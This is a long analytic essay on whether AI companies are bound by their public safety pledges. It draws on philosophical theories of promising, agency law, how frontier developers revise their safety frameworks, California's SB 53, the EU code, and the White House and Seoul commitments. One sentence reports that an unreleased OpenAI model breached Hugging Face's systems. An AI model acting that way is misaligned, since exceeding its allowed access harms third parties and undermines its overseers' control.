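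For John Rawls, promising is a practice with rules, like baseball. Its central rule is that people who say "I promise" in the right circumstances must do what they said, unless an excuse applies. Anyone who voluntarily benefits from a just practice has to follow its rules, since otherwise they are free-riding on everyone else. Companies benefit from promising because customers, staff and officials rely on their word when dealing with them. Scanlon objected that this account misidentifies who is wronged, since if Ruth stays in bed, she wrongs Daniel and not the practice of promising. The objection is convincing in Ruth's case but weaker in A's, because A made its pledge to no one in particular. A pledge addressed to the world may be most naturally understood as creating a duty to everyone who depends on the practice.

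Liberman (2022), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that to promise something is to express that you have resolved to do it. Resolving to do something commits you to doing it, all else being equal, and Liberman argues that expressing the resolution in public commits you in the same way, whether or not you have it. On this theory, A's critics would not need to argue about whether companies have minds, and A could not escape its commitment by showing that its executives never meant the sentence. The theory's implications for retraction are less clear, since people can normally reconsider their own resolutions.

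Gilbert holds that promises are joint commitments. *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin, 2025) explains that, on her view, when Ruth promises Daniel that she will drive, the two jointly commit to endorse, as a body, a plan on which Ruth drives. Daniel has to do something that amounts to accepting. And since no party can ordinarily end a joint commitment alone, Daniel can't release Ruth on his own. Gilbert defends this last claim with a case in which Joe promises to return Jane's book on Tuesday. Jane calls to say he can keep it, but Joe insists on returning it because he promised. Gilbert doubts that Jane can then declare the promise over. Salice and Massin reply that Jane has ended Joe's obligation but hasn't forbidden him to return the book, and this seems the better description.

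Gilbert also offers a modified version, in which both sides understand that the commitment lasts only as long as the promisee wants it to. Salice and Massin object that a promisee can release the promisor even if neither has ever thought about release.

The accounts give different answers when the facts about A's readers change:

| Does A owe the sixty days? | Readers believe the sentence and plan around it | Readers see it but don't believe it | Nobody outside A reads it |
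|---|---|---|---|
| Power over one's own conduct (Raz, Owens) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Invited assurance (Scanlon) | Yes, to those readers | Probably not | No |
| Rules of a useful practice (Rawls) | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Expressed resolution (Liberman) | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Joint commitment (Gilbert) | Only to readers who accept | Only to readers who accept | No |

### A promisee that never answered

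Nobody outside A replied to the sentence on its website, but Salice and Massin argue that only some promises need an answer. "I will take care of your children for the next three days" plainly needs one. But suppose Laura tells her flatmate Sam that she promises to go running at five, and Sam carries on washing the dishes and says nothing. If she shows no sign of going at five, he can still demand that she go, which he could not have done if she had only told him her plans.

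The usual reason for requiring acceptance is to protect people from promises they don't want. Salice and Massin answer that promisees already have protection, because they can release the promisor. That answer works for Sam but not for the public, which has no more means of releasing A than of accepting A's promise. Still, sixty days of testing has little effect on outsiders except a longer wait for new models, so the lack of protection is not a strong reason to deny that A is bound.

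Acceptance might also come later, or from somebody else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hallie Liberto argues that it can come after the obligation has begun. A hospital that bought A's models because of the sixty-day sentence might then count as accepting the promise. Albrecht argues that promisors can accept on behalf of people who are unable to, as parents do when they promise a small child a good education. But this works only for promisors who are already responsible for the promisee. A is not the public's guardian, and it would be too convenient for companies if they could accept their own promises on the public's behalf.

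On Gilbert's account, therefore, the company has made no promise to the public, because the public never accepted one. The missing acceptance matters much less on the other accounts, although Scanlon's conditions limit the obligation to people whom the assurance reached.

The lack of anyone to speak for the public affects the enforcement of a promise more than the obligation to keep it. Most people think a promise to a small child is binding even though the child can't enforce it. If nobody can speak for the public, nobody can demand the tests on its behalf or waive them, but A still has the same reasons to run them.

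### A promisor whose people change

Ruth will be the same person on Friday as she was on Monday, but after two years A may have a new chief executive, board and owners. Collins and Lawford-Smith consider two ways in which a later group can count as the same one. Its beliefs and decisions may descend from earlier ones, or enough of its members may stay on at each stage while others come and go. Ordinary turnover breaks neither link, so it doesn't weaken A's obligation. Mergers are harder to judge. They mention a corporation that makes a promise to its shareholders shortly before a larger corporation absorbs it, and they don't say whether the promise survives. They argue that a person's identity can also break down, so such cases don't show that groups as such are unable to keep promises.

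A company can decide or promise something only through its procedures, so if an enthusiastic employee posted the sentence without authority, A may never have promised anything. If A did promise, a board vote to stop the tests would end its policy of testing, but wouldn't by itself end its promise to test. Collins and Lawford-Smith compare a group's replacing an earlier decision to a person's changing her mind, and Ruth's change of mind on Thursday did not free her from her promise.

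A's directors also owe duties to others, such as its shareholders. People who doubt that groups have the full range of obligations often point to duties like these. Peter Singer, for example, has written that an art gallery that spent its funds on the global poor would probably breach the terms on which its founders set it up. If A is under a similar constraint, that constraint may sometimes override its obligation to test.

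That doesn't cancel the obligation, just as Ruth's promise isn't cancelled when her employer wants her at work on Friday. A also partly created the conflict, since its directors presumably knew about the shareholders when they approved the sentence. A gallery that had publicly promised money to the poor would be in a different position from one that had only been asked for it.

### Promises to voters

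Of the cases philosophers have studied, election promises are the closest to a company's promise to the public, because candidates make them to millions of people who can't individually reply. Norris (2022), in *On the Ontology of Promises and Promissory Obligations*, argues that election promises create moral obligations, mostly because candidates and voters behave as if they do. In 1988 George H. W. Bush told voters, "Read my lips: no new taxes." He signed tax increases in 1990, members of his own party used this against him in the next primaries, and he said publicly that he regretted the increases.

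In ordinary conversation, "read my lips" only adds emphasis, but in a campaign it made a promise. Norris thinks statements of intention work the same way. A candidate who says he intends to ban fracking has promised to do it, even though a friend who says she intends to come to dinner hasn't promised to come. If Norris is right, a company that writes "we intend" in a formal public pledge may have made a stronger commitment than the word "intend" suggests.

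Voters punish candidates for breaking their word, which suggests that they expect some sincerity from campaigns, though some people see campaigns as political theatre. Polls do show widespread distrust of politicians, but studies find that politicians keep a large share of their promises. Norris cites research by Stefan Müller which found that the media now report broken promises about twice as often as kept ones.

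Eric Beerbohm objects that a legislator can't really promise results because lawmaking is always a joint activity. Norris answers that candidates could word their promises to allow for this, and that presidents can veto bills by themselves. The objection is even weaker against A, which doesn't need anyone's vote to delay its own release.

Voters can't easily enforce promises, because they must wait for the next election and then judge the whole candidate at once. Norris rightly treats this as a practical problem. A contractor who can't afford to sue a wealthy developer still has a valid contract. The public has even less control over A, which never stands for election. This also affects who can enforce a promise by A, but it doesn't settle whether A made one.

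Norris also argues that voters can release a politician from a promise by changing their minds as a group, since they accepted it as a group when they elected her. Suppose Donald Trump had won the popular vote after promising to build a wall on the Mexican border, and most voters had then turned against the wall. On this view, he would no longer owe it to anyone. His supporters could not hold him to it, because they were only part of the group he made the promise to.

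The philosopher Nicholas Southwood objected to Norris that an electorate may not be the right kind of group to accept a promise or release someone from it. Norris replies that voters disagree about candidates but share an understanding that they are together choosing a representative by agreed rules. This reply works better for accepting a promise than for releasing someone from it, because an election has rules for turning millions of votes into one decision, and no such rules exist for a shift in public opinion. By Pettit's standard, a group's members must go along with whoever speaks for it, and voters have never agreed to let pollsters speak for them.

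A is in a worse position than a candidate on both counts. Voters never accepted its commitment in an election, and the people it addressed live under many governments. If an opinion poll could release a company, A could commission one with a question that favors release, such as whether people would like better medical AI two months sooner.

### Permanent, or never owed to the public?

If A made its promise to the public as a body, only the public can release it, and the public has no way to do so. A would then owe sixty days of testing for as long as it released models, even if somebody invented a better test that took an hour. If that seems absurd, perhaps A never owed the tests to the public as a body. But then it is hard to say whom A would wrong by stopping, and the promise starts to look like one A made to itself. Thomas Hobbes thought that such promises don't bind, because whoever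 can bind himself can also release himself.

One response is to accept that the promise is permanent but deny that this is so bad. A permanent obligation can still be outweighed, and A would surely be justified in switching to the better test. But it would need a good reason every time it departed from the promise, and it would never be free of it in the way Ruth was when the cast came off.

Other philosophers would say that A's sentence didn't need a promisee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kyle Fruh's view that oaths bind people without being owed to anyone, and Liberman's view that oaths and vows are "exceptionless resolutions". A's sentence resembles a doctor's oath in some ways. If it was an oath, A can be bound although nobody has a demand-right against it. Outsiders may criticise A for stopping the tests, but they can't demand them as something A owes them. This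 still doesn't explain how an oath ends, and if an oath really has no exceptions, A is worse off than before.

Someone could also act for the public. Lovett and Riedener note that a person can acquire a claim through an agent who accepts a promise for her, so a legislature or regulator might accept A's promise for its country's citizens and later release A from it. It would need the authority to do this, and it could not act for people in other countries. A could make this easier by naming such a body in the promise.

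The promise may also have had implied limits. Few people who read a company's website would take "every new model" to mean every model the company ever makes. If A and its readers both understood that A could revise the promise after giving fair notice, then A needs no release to do so, just as a signatory with an exit clause needs none to leave.

The most convincing solution, at least for pledges that people have acted on, is to say that A owes the tests separately to each person or organisation that took up its assurance, and that each can release A from its own claim. This explains whom A lets down by withdrawing, without supposing that the public is a body that could agree to the withdrawal. It leaves out people who never heard of the pledge, including some whom an untested model might hurt. Any complaint they have against A must rest on something other than the promise.

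So if A announced that it was stopping, customers who arrived the following year would have no claim to the tests, because A would no longer be inviting anyone to expect them. The hospital that chose A's models because of the sentence would keep its claim unless it released A or the sentence, fairly read, had allowed A to stop.

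## Who can commit a company, and by what procedure can it change the commitment?

Suppose the hospital complains when A stops the tests, and A answers that the sixty-day sentence was never A's, because the head of policy posted it without the board's knowledge. A company can act only through people, so the hospital has to show that this person's act counts as A's. The same problem arises when A wants to leave, because somebody at A has to make that decision too.

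### How an employee's act becomes the company's

The law of agency covers when one person's acts bind another person or an organisation. Strictly, it applies to legal relations such as contracts, but it is a reasonable guide to whom a pledge commits, even when no court would enforce it.

The simplest case is actual authority, which the company gives to the employee. A's board might pass a resolution telling the head of policy to publish the sentence. Authority can also come with a job. A chief executive, for example, doesn't need a new board vote for every supply contract. But a pledge that delays every future model by two months is a much bigger decision, and boards often reserve those for themselves, so even a chief executive may not be able to make it alone.

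Outsiders usually can't see what a board has authorised, and the doctrine of apparent authority protects them. Suppose A sends its head of policy to M's signing ceremony and introduces her as its representative. B, C and M can reasonably believe that she may sign for A, so her signature commits A even if the board had privately told her not to. Their belief has to come from something A did. If a junior engineer turned up uninvited and merely claimed that he could sign, his signature would not commit A.

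Apparent authority doesn't fit well with Collins and Lawford-Smith's two-step account of group promises, because the head of policy announced a commitment that A had not decided to make. But A did decide to put her in a position where others would trust her, and it seems fairer for A than for M to bear the consequences of A's poor supervision.

A company can also approve an act afterwards, which is called ratification. A's board could do this by a vote or by its conduct. If the directors read the sentence in February, leave it on the website and let the sales team quote it to hospitals for a year, they have adopted it, and it legally counts as A's from the day it went up. This works only if the directors knew the important facts. If they thought the sentence covered a single model, they haven't approved tests for all of them by staying silent. They also can't ratify only part of it, keeping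 the customers it brought in but rejecting the delays.

Ratification by conduct probably matters most for pledges that executives sign at public events, perhaps before their boards have met. If a company whose chief executive signed the 2026 White House accord hires an outside auditor and cites the accord as its reason, it will struggle to argue later that he signed only for himself.

### Does leaving need the same approval as joining?

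A natural rule is that whoever had the power to adopt a policy can also end it. If A's chief executive made the pledge within her own authority, she can presumably drop it as A's policy. If the board approved the pledge, she can't, because that would overrule the board. If she announced a withdrawal anyway, the hospital could fairly ask whether the directors had agreed to it.

A safety commitment should arguably be harder to weaken than to adopt. Companies tend to make pledges when they are easy to keep, and want to leave when keeping them becomes difficult. By then, the directors who approved the pledge may be under the most pressure to drop it. A company could let its safety staff tighten the policy by themselves but require the full board and an outside body to agree before anyone loosened it.

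It can be hard to tell whether a change weakens a policy. If A replaces sixty days of general testing with twenty days of testing by specialists, people could reasonably disagree about whether it has done so. A company might also promise less if it expected changing its commitment to be difficult. A could put unclear cases through the stricter procedure, but the second problem is hard to answer, except by saying that a modest pledge the company keeps may be worth more than an ambitious one it later drops.

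### How four companies can change their policies

The largest developers change their policies often. In December 2025, METR listed the versions then current at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. By the end of April 2026, the first three companies had replaced theirs. OpenAI was rewriting its own by August, after one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

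Anthropic has the clearest rule about who decides. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also elects some of the company's directors. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a repost of the company's original announcement, records that the board approved the first version and that changes already required its approval after consultation with the Trust.

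The other companies are less definite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own approach to severe risks, while the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. Various executives and an internal safety group may propose changes to the newer document, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes then go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight". The section describing these steps is titled "Update and approval process", but it names nobody whose approval a change needs.

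Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the review of a new version to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", without naming them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for updates, under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer. The board oversees the company's compliance in general, but the accountability section gives it no specific role in updates.

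| Company | Who decides on a change | Who else has a part | When the public learns of it | Earlier versions | Can an outsider block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the Trust advises | On or before the day it takes effect | On the company's website | No; the Trust gives only advice |
| OpenAI (*Frontier Governance Framework*) | Not named | Legal department runs the process; two boards oversee material changes | Within 30 days after a material change | First version dates from May 2026; changelog for material changes | No outsider named |
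| Google DeepMind | Not named | Unnamed "governance bodies" review | No deadline in the section on updates | On the company's website | No outsider named |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates | Chief AI Officer supervises | The company announced version 2 on the day it published it | An outside archive holds version 1.1 | No outsider named among those responsible |

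The Trust is the closest thing to an outside body with a say in changes to the policy, but it cannot block them. This seems deliberate, because the policy does give the Trust a veto elsewhere. When Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely because its rivals would create much the same risk anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. The board could remove that veto after only consulting the Trust, but it would have to do so publicly, and it might hesitate to override a body that chooses some of the board's members.

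Anthropic has used its procedure both to add checks and to loosen them. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising the completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. It said some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That may well be right, but the procedure gave the employees who lost access no right to a say in the change.

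The update clauses at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't require a higher level of approval for weakening a policy than for strengthening it. Anthropic comes closest to adding such protection in the rules for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals, where it promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't reach it. But it also says these goals are not hard commitments, so the extra protection applies to its least binding pledges.

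### What readers can learn from the old versions

A reader who has only the current text of a commitment can't tell what the company removed. Google DeepMind lists all four versions of its framework with their dates, from May 2024 to April 2026. The framework describes what changed in the latest version but explains little about why.

In April 2026, Meta replaced its *Frontier AI Framework* with a new policy under a different title. Meta had warned in the earlier policy that it expected to update it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the replacement, when it was published, as "significantly updated and more rigorous". Readers can judge that description only by comparing the two texts. The earlier one survives in AGORA, an outside archive of AI policy documents, but a reader who knows only the new title might not realise that it exists.

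Anthropic keeps the fullest record, with nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Its public list (Anthropic, 2026) includes marked-up comparisons for several of them, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026. This makes the biggest change the hardest to check line by line, although a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable. The policy's changelog covers the rewrite in two sentences and links to a longer explanation.

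A company's summary of a policy change can also leave out a commitment it dropped. On its website, Anthropic described version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, as making "minor updates", including a new commitment to reconsider all its danger thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog inside the policy adds that the company had decided to drop an older commitment, to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic's stated reason was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Someone who read only the website would not have learned that the new commitment replaced an older one.

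### Changing what a company does without changing the text

A company can sometimes avoid part of a policy without amending it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so one employee can decide what an unclear commitment requires. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for models that reach each of its danger thresholds, but it may also go ahead if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate, so it could give a model less security than it recommends.

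Some discretion is unavoidable, because nobody can write rules in advance for every model. But a company could use that discretion to avoid whatever approval and publicity an amendment would involve. If A's sentence had promised "sixty days of testing, or whatever A considers sufficient", A could have stopped after ten days without asking its board or telling anyone.

Anthropic reported that, in its policy's first year, it finished one round of safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also reported replacing some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy, although on one reading the text required an amendment. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In the next version, released in October 2024, it extended the interval between evaluations to six months and rewrote the ambiguous definition.

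Anthropic's earlier evaluations remained late even after it lengthened the interval. An amendment can change what a company must do next, but if A runs only fifty days of tests in February and shortens the period to forty in March, it still broke the commitment in force in February. Anthropic acknowledged this by listing its own shortfalls. The sequence is still a little uncomfortable, because the company missed a deadline and then gave itself a longer one. Its explanation, that a three-month cycle led to rushed testing, is plausible, but the company didn't need any outside body to accept it.

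Anthropic now commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could presumably find that the board had changed the policy without first consulting the Trust. The reviewer would not assess whether the change was wise, because the review excludes "substantive outcomes".

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turns parts of this into legal duties for large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must comply with its own framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of these duties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of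 any such developer's annual revenue.

Suppose A is such a developer and the sixty days are in its framework. On 1 March it cuts the sixty days to twenty, and on 20 March it releases a model after twenty-five days of testing. It has until 31 March to publish the change and its reasons. The public could therefore believe for eleven days that A had broken its framework, while A would say it had followed the new one. A court might well doubt that an unpublished text can replace a published one, but A could at least point to the 30-day period in its defense. Anthropic's own rule would require the new text to be public by 1 March, so a voluntary policy can require earlier notice than the statute does. But people like the hospital would still have no time to prepare if the change were published on the day it took effect.

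These duties apply to whichever document a developer treats as its framework under the law, which may not be its best-known policy. Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for this purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and leaves the statute's definition to separate documents. OpenAI likewise made the *Frontier Governance Framework* its document for the California law. When it published that framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* would remain the foundation of its approach and include practices that go beyond the law.

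This split probably leaves a company freest to change its most far-reaching promises, though there are innocent reasons for it. Lawyers need stable definitions, and safety teams want room to experiment. The 30-day rule seems not to apply if Anthropic or OpenAI drops a voluntary practice that was never in its legal document. Another part of SB 53 could still matter, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear, so a company that abandoned a practice but kept advertising it would risk violating the law.

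The legislature intended a modest law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. Developers can also adjust one of the law's timetables. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing (Mayer Brown, 2025).

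New York's RAISE Act will similarly require large developers to publish a framework and any changes they make to it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company can have broken it yet.

In the European Union, the duties come partly from a code of practice that companies choose to sign. A signatory to the safety part of the code must keep its framework up to date, record how and why it changed each version, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text of any update within five business days of confirming it. The public may see less than the AI Office does. OpenAI, for example, treats its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of a fuller document, so the summary may not show every change to that document.

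OpenAI has also committed to assessing the framework at least once a year. If it finds it is not following the code, it will write a plan to fix this and will update the framework "as appropriate". The company could start complying with the framework again, or it could revise the text to be closer to what it already does. The code limits the second option, because a framework that fell below the code's requirements would put the company in breach.

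A signatory that withdrew from the code would gain less than A would by leaving its pledge with B, C and M, because the AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider that doesn't follow an approved code has to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can therefore withdraw from the code without anyone's agreement, but it still has to meet its duties under the Act.

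### What a duty to give notice and reasons concedes

California's SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the change and justify it. The state could have required its approval before a developer weakened a framework, or required each version to stay in force for a fixed period, but it did neither. A rule about announcing a change makes sense only if the company may make the change, so SB 53 implicitly allows a developer to rewrite its framework alone. The statute also sets no test for the justification, so a developer that wrote "our competitors test for less time" would have given a reason, even if nobody outside the company thought it was a good one.

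The requirement still rules out some quieter ways of backing out, such as rewriting a framework without explaining why. Once a developer publishes a reason, others can hold it to that reason. If A blames a shortage of testers for the shorter period, and the shortage ends, A's customers can ask why it hasn't restored the sixty days.

The permission is also limited in scope. Where the law requires shops to display price changes, a shop may raise its prices, but it must still honor a promise to charge a customer the old price until Saturday. Similarly, A can fully comply with SB 53 when it cuts the tests to twenty days, and the hospital may still have a complaint. The state has agreed only that A may change its framework, and A did not promise the tests to the state.

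## Did the pledges of 2023 and 2024 let companies leave, and have companies kept them?

AI developers made their two best-known sets of pledges to governments, at the White House in 2023 and around the Seoul summit in 2024, before any of these laws applied to them. A signatory that wants to leave therefore has to start from the wording it agreed to. Neither text has an exit clause, but the White House text includes a condition under which the pledges lapse, and the Seoul text lets companies revise their approaches. A company could try to use either term to leave.

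### When do the 2023 pledges end?

Seven companies made the White House pledges in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The pledges cover eight areas, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), labelling AI-generated images and sound, and researching bias.

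In most of the White House list, companies "commit", "agree" or "pledge" to do things, or "will" do them. The wording on how long the commitments last is weaker, because companies only "intend" them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. On a narrow reading, this lets a company change its plans whenever it likes.

The word "intend" is probably best read as letting a company stop early, but only for a reason that has come up since the pledge, and only if it tells people. If it let a company stop for any reason, the pledges would be nearly worthless. Suppose Ruth had told Daniel, "I promise to drive you on Fridays, and I intend to keep it up until the cast comes off." If she then found a job with Friday shifts, she could fairly remind him that she had only intended to continue. But he would feel cheated if she stopped after a week because driving bored her.

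It is also hard to say when the pledges lapse. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, overlaps with the 2023 commitment to test whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. Laws on watermarking are also coming, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it is preparing to comply with them. But the companies also agreed to support AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and early cancer detection. No legislature is likely to require that, so the pledges may never lapse if they can only lapse together.

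It makes more sense to read the commitments as lapsing one at a time, because the companies presented them as a step towards "a generative AI legal and policy regime". On this reading, a large developer could argue that its testing commitment ended in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, but that its commitment to research bias continues. A smaller signatory could hardly make the same argument, because SB 53's main duties don't apply to it.

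Companies made the pledge at the White House, so the regulations in question are presumably American, and perhaps federal, though a company might also point to rules elsewhere, such as the European Union's. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

The commitments that mention particular models can also stop applying without ending, because they cover only powerful new models. For the first seven companies, which signed in July 2023, Wang and colleagues report that this meant models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". For the September group it meant models stronger than the company's own best. Suppose company A's new model is twice as good as its last one but slightly worse than company B's. A must test it under the September wording, but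 may not have to under the July wording if "current" means the frontier on the day of release. If "current" means the frontier of July 2023, the commitment still covers nearly every leading model released since.

### Did the change of president release anyone?

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. As Wang and colleagues observe, this left the companies' commitments in place, because the companies had made the pledges themselves.

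He might have been able to release the companies in another way. If they owed their pledges to the US government, the government could free them whoever was in charge, just as Oxford could release someone from a contract after all the staff who negotiated it had left. But a release has to be directed at the companies, and revoking an order they weren't party to doesn't do that. The list ties the end of the commitments to new regulations and not to an election, so nothing in it would support the companies if they replied that they had been cooperating with one particular administration.

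In 2023 the Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". After the change of president in January 2025, a company that skipped its tests had much less reason to expect a complaint from the White House, though the case for running them had not weakened.

A company could also argue that the executive order released it from its pledges. Wang and colleagues class the order as a mandatory requirement, so the company could say that the order was the regulation that was to end the pledges. The pledges would then have lapsed in 2023, and revoking the order would not have revived them. But Apple made the same pledges in July 2024, while the order was in force. It would have been odd for Apple and the White House to announce commitments that both thought had already ended.

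### Anthropic's deletion in March 2025

Around the start of March 2025, a watchdog group called the Midas Project reported that Anthropic had removed several of its 2023 commitments from its Transparency Hub, where it describes its voluntary pledges and how it is meeting them. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the deleted material included pledges to share information about AI risks with industry and government, and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic seems to have given no notice. It left up a separate set of Biden-era pledges about sexual-abuse images.

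Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The accounts of the deletion and Clark's reply are second-hand, but the company's own later record is consistent with his statement. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed the White House commitments on the hub as the fourth of eight sets it had made.

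The deletion was a retraction only if Anthropic meant it to end the commitments, rather than just to tidy its website. Clark's statement is evidence that Anthropic meant to stay committed, but he made it after the Midas Project had drawn attention to the deletion, when admitting to a withdrawal would have been embarrassing. It is also unclear why Anthropic would have left up the pledges on sexual-abuse images if it was removing Biden-era material generally. The August listing is better evidence, because Anthropic published it under its own name and anyone can cite it against the company.

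Even if someone at Anthropic meant to end the commitments, deleting them without notice was a poor way to do it, because companies and officials who were counting on its information about risks had no chance to object. It seems reasonable to expect a company that makes a commitment in public to end it in public too. And if the deletion did end the commitments, Anthropic arguably made them again when it put them back on its list.

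The list is of limited use for checking whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments. The hub links most of the company's practices to related commitments, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Seoul commitments. But neither the August 2025 nor the July 2026 edition links any practice to the White House's 2023 list.

Deleting the 2023 pledges would also have achieved less than it appeared to, because Anthropic had agreed to most of them again in 2024. The Seoul text repeats the White House list almost item by item, though it drops the explicit mention of bias and includes research on societal risks in general. Nine of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had also made the White House pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If a new law ended their 2023 commitments, these companies would still have very similar ones in force.

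### What the companies promised in Seoul

Governments had some reason to want firmer terms in 2024. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. A company that has not promised a date can delay access for a long time.

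The full Seoul text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if it can't. In the extreme case, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025.

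| | White House pledges, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, 20 later |
| Promise to stop | None | Not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds |
| When they lapse | When regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | No term |
| Revision | No term | Approaches "may evolve" if the company publishes its reasons |
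| Exit clause | None | None |
| Dated duty | None | Publish a framework by the summit in France |

The promise to stop is much stronger than anything in the 2023 list, but each company controls when it applies. A company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has exceeded them. If A's new model exceeded its threshold, A could raise the threshold. The text limits this a little, because A would have to explain how it chose the new threshold, and outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has breached it.

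The revision term comes closest to letting a company leave. It allows companies to change their "approaches" to three outcomes: managing risks effectively, being accountable, and being open with outsiders. A company that changes its approach must publish the change and the reasons for it. So A could replace one kind of test with another, but it could not stop managing risks and call that a new approach.

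It is less clear whether A could drop the promise to stop, but the better reading is probably that it could not. The promise covers the case in which no available mitigation is enough, so it applies when the approaches have failed. It is also the only place in the eight numbered paragraphs where the companies "commit" to something directly, instead of saying that they "will" do it. A company's lawyer could still argue that the promise may evolve, because the approaches that may evolve are those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" and the promise is in paragraph IV.

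It is unclear who, if anyone, could release a company from this promise. The British and South Korean governments announced that the companies had "agreed to" the commitments, which suggests that they or the other companies might have a claim. But each company writes its own framework, sets its own thresholds and can stop its own models without help from the others, so these look more like parallel commitments than a joint one. If so, a company would not need the others' consent to leave, although it would still owe something to anyone who had relied on its word.

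### Who published a framework?

The duty to publish a framework is easier to check than the promise to stop, and harder to escape because it appears in the opening paragraph rather than among the approaches that may evolve.

At least two companies missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Mistral, of France, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had not published one in June 2026, sixteen months late. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each done so. The index covers only nine developers, two of which never signed, so it doesn't give a full list of the signatories that were late.

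Companies that joined late have a better excuse for missing the deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added more companies on 7 February 2025, only days before the Paris summit. Mistral and Zhipu were among the original sixteen and had almost nine months to meet the deadline.

Mistral signed a document that required a framework by a fixed date, and it presumably believed that the document required something of it. It could still argue that the duty never applied to it, because the commitments concern only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In response to the index, Mistral told Axios that its models are open weight, so the businesses using them can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a reasonable view of where the controls belong, but Mistral could have set it out in a framework.

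Companies that met the deadline may not have changed anything to meet it. Anthropic, for instance, had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before it signed the pledge in Seoul, so its compliance does not show that the pledge influenced it.

### How well did companies keep the 2023 pledges?

The most detailed check of the White House pledges is by Wang and colleagues, who used public evidence up to the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored 16 companies on every one. A company got a 1 if they found enough evidence in its own documents to show it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. They read the companies' reports, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to check for anything they had missed.

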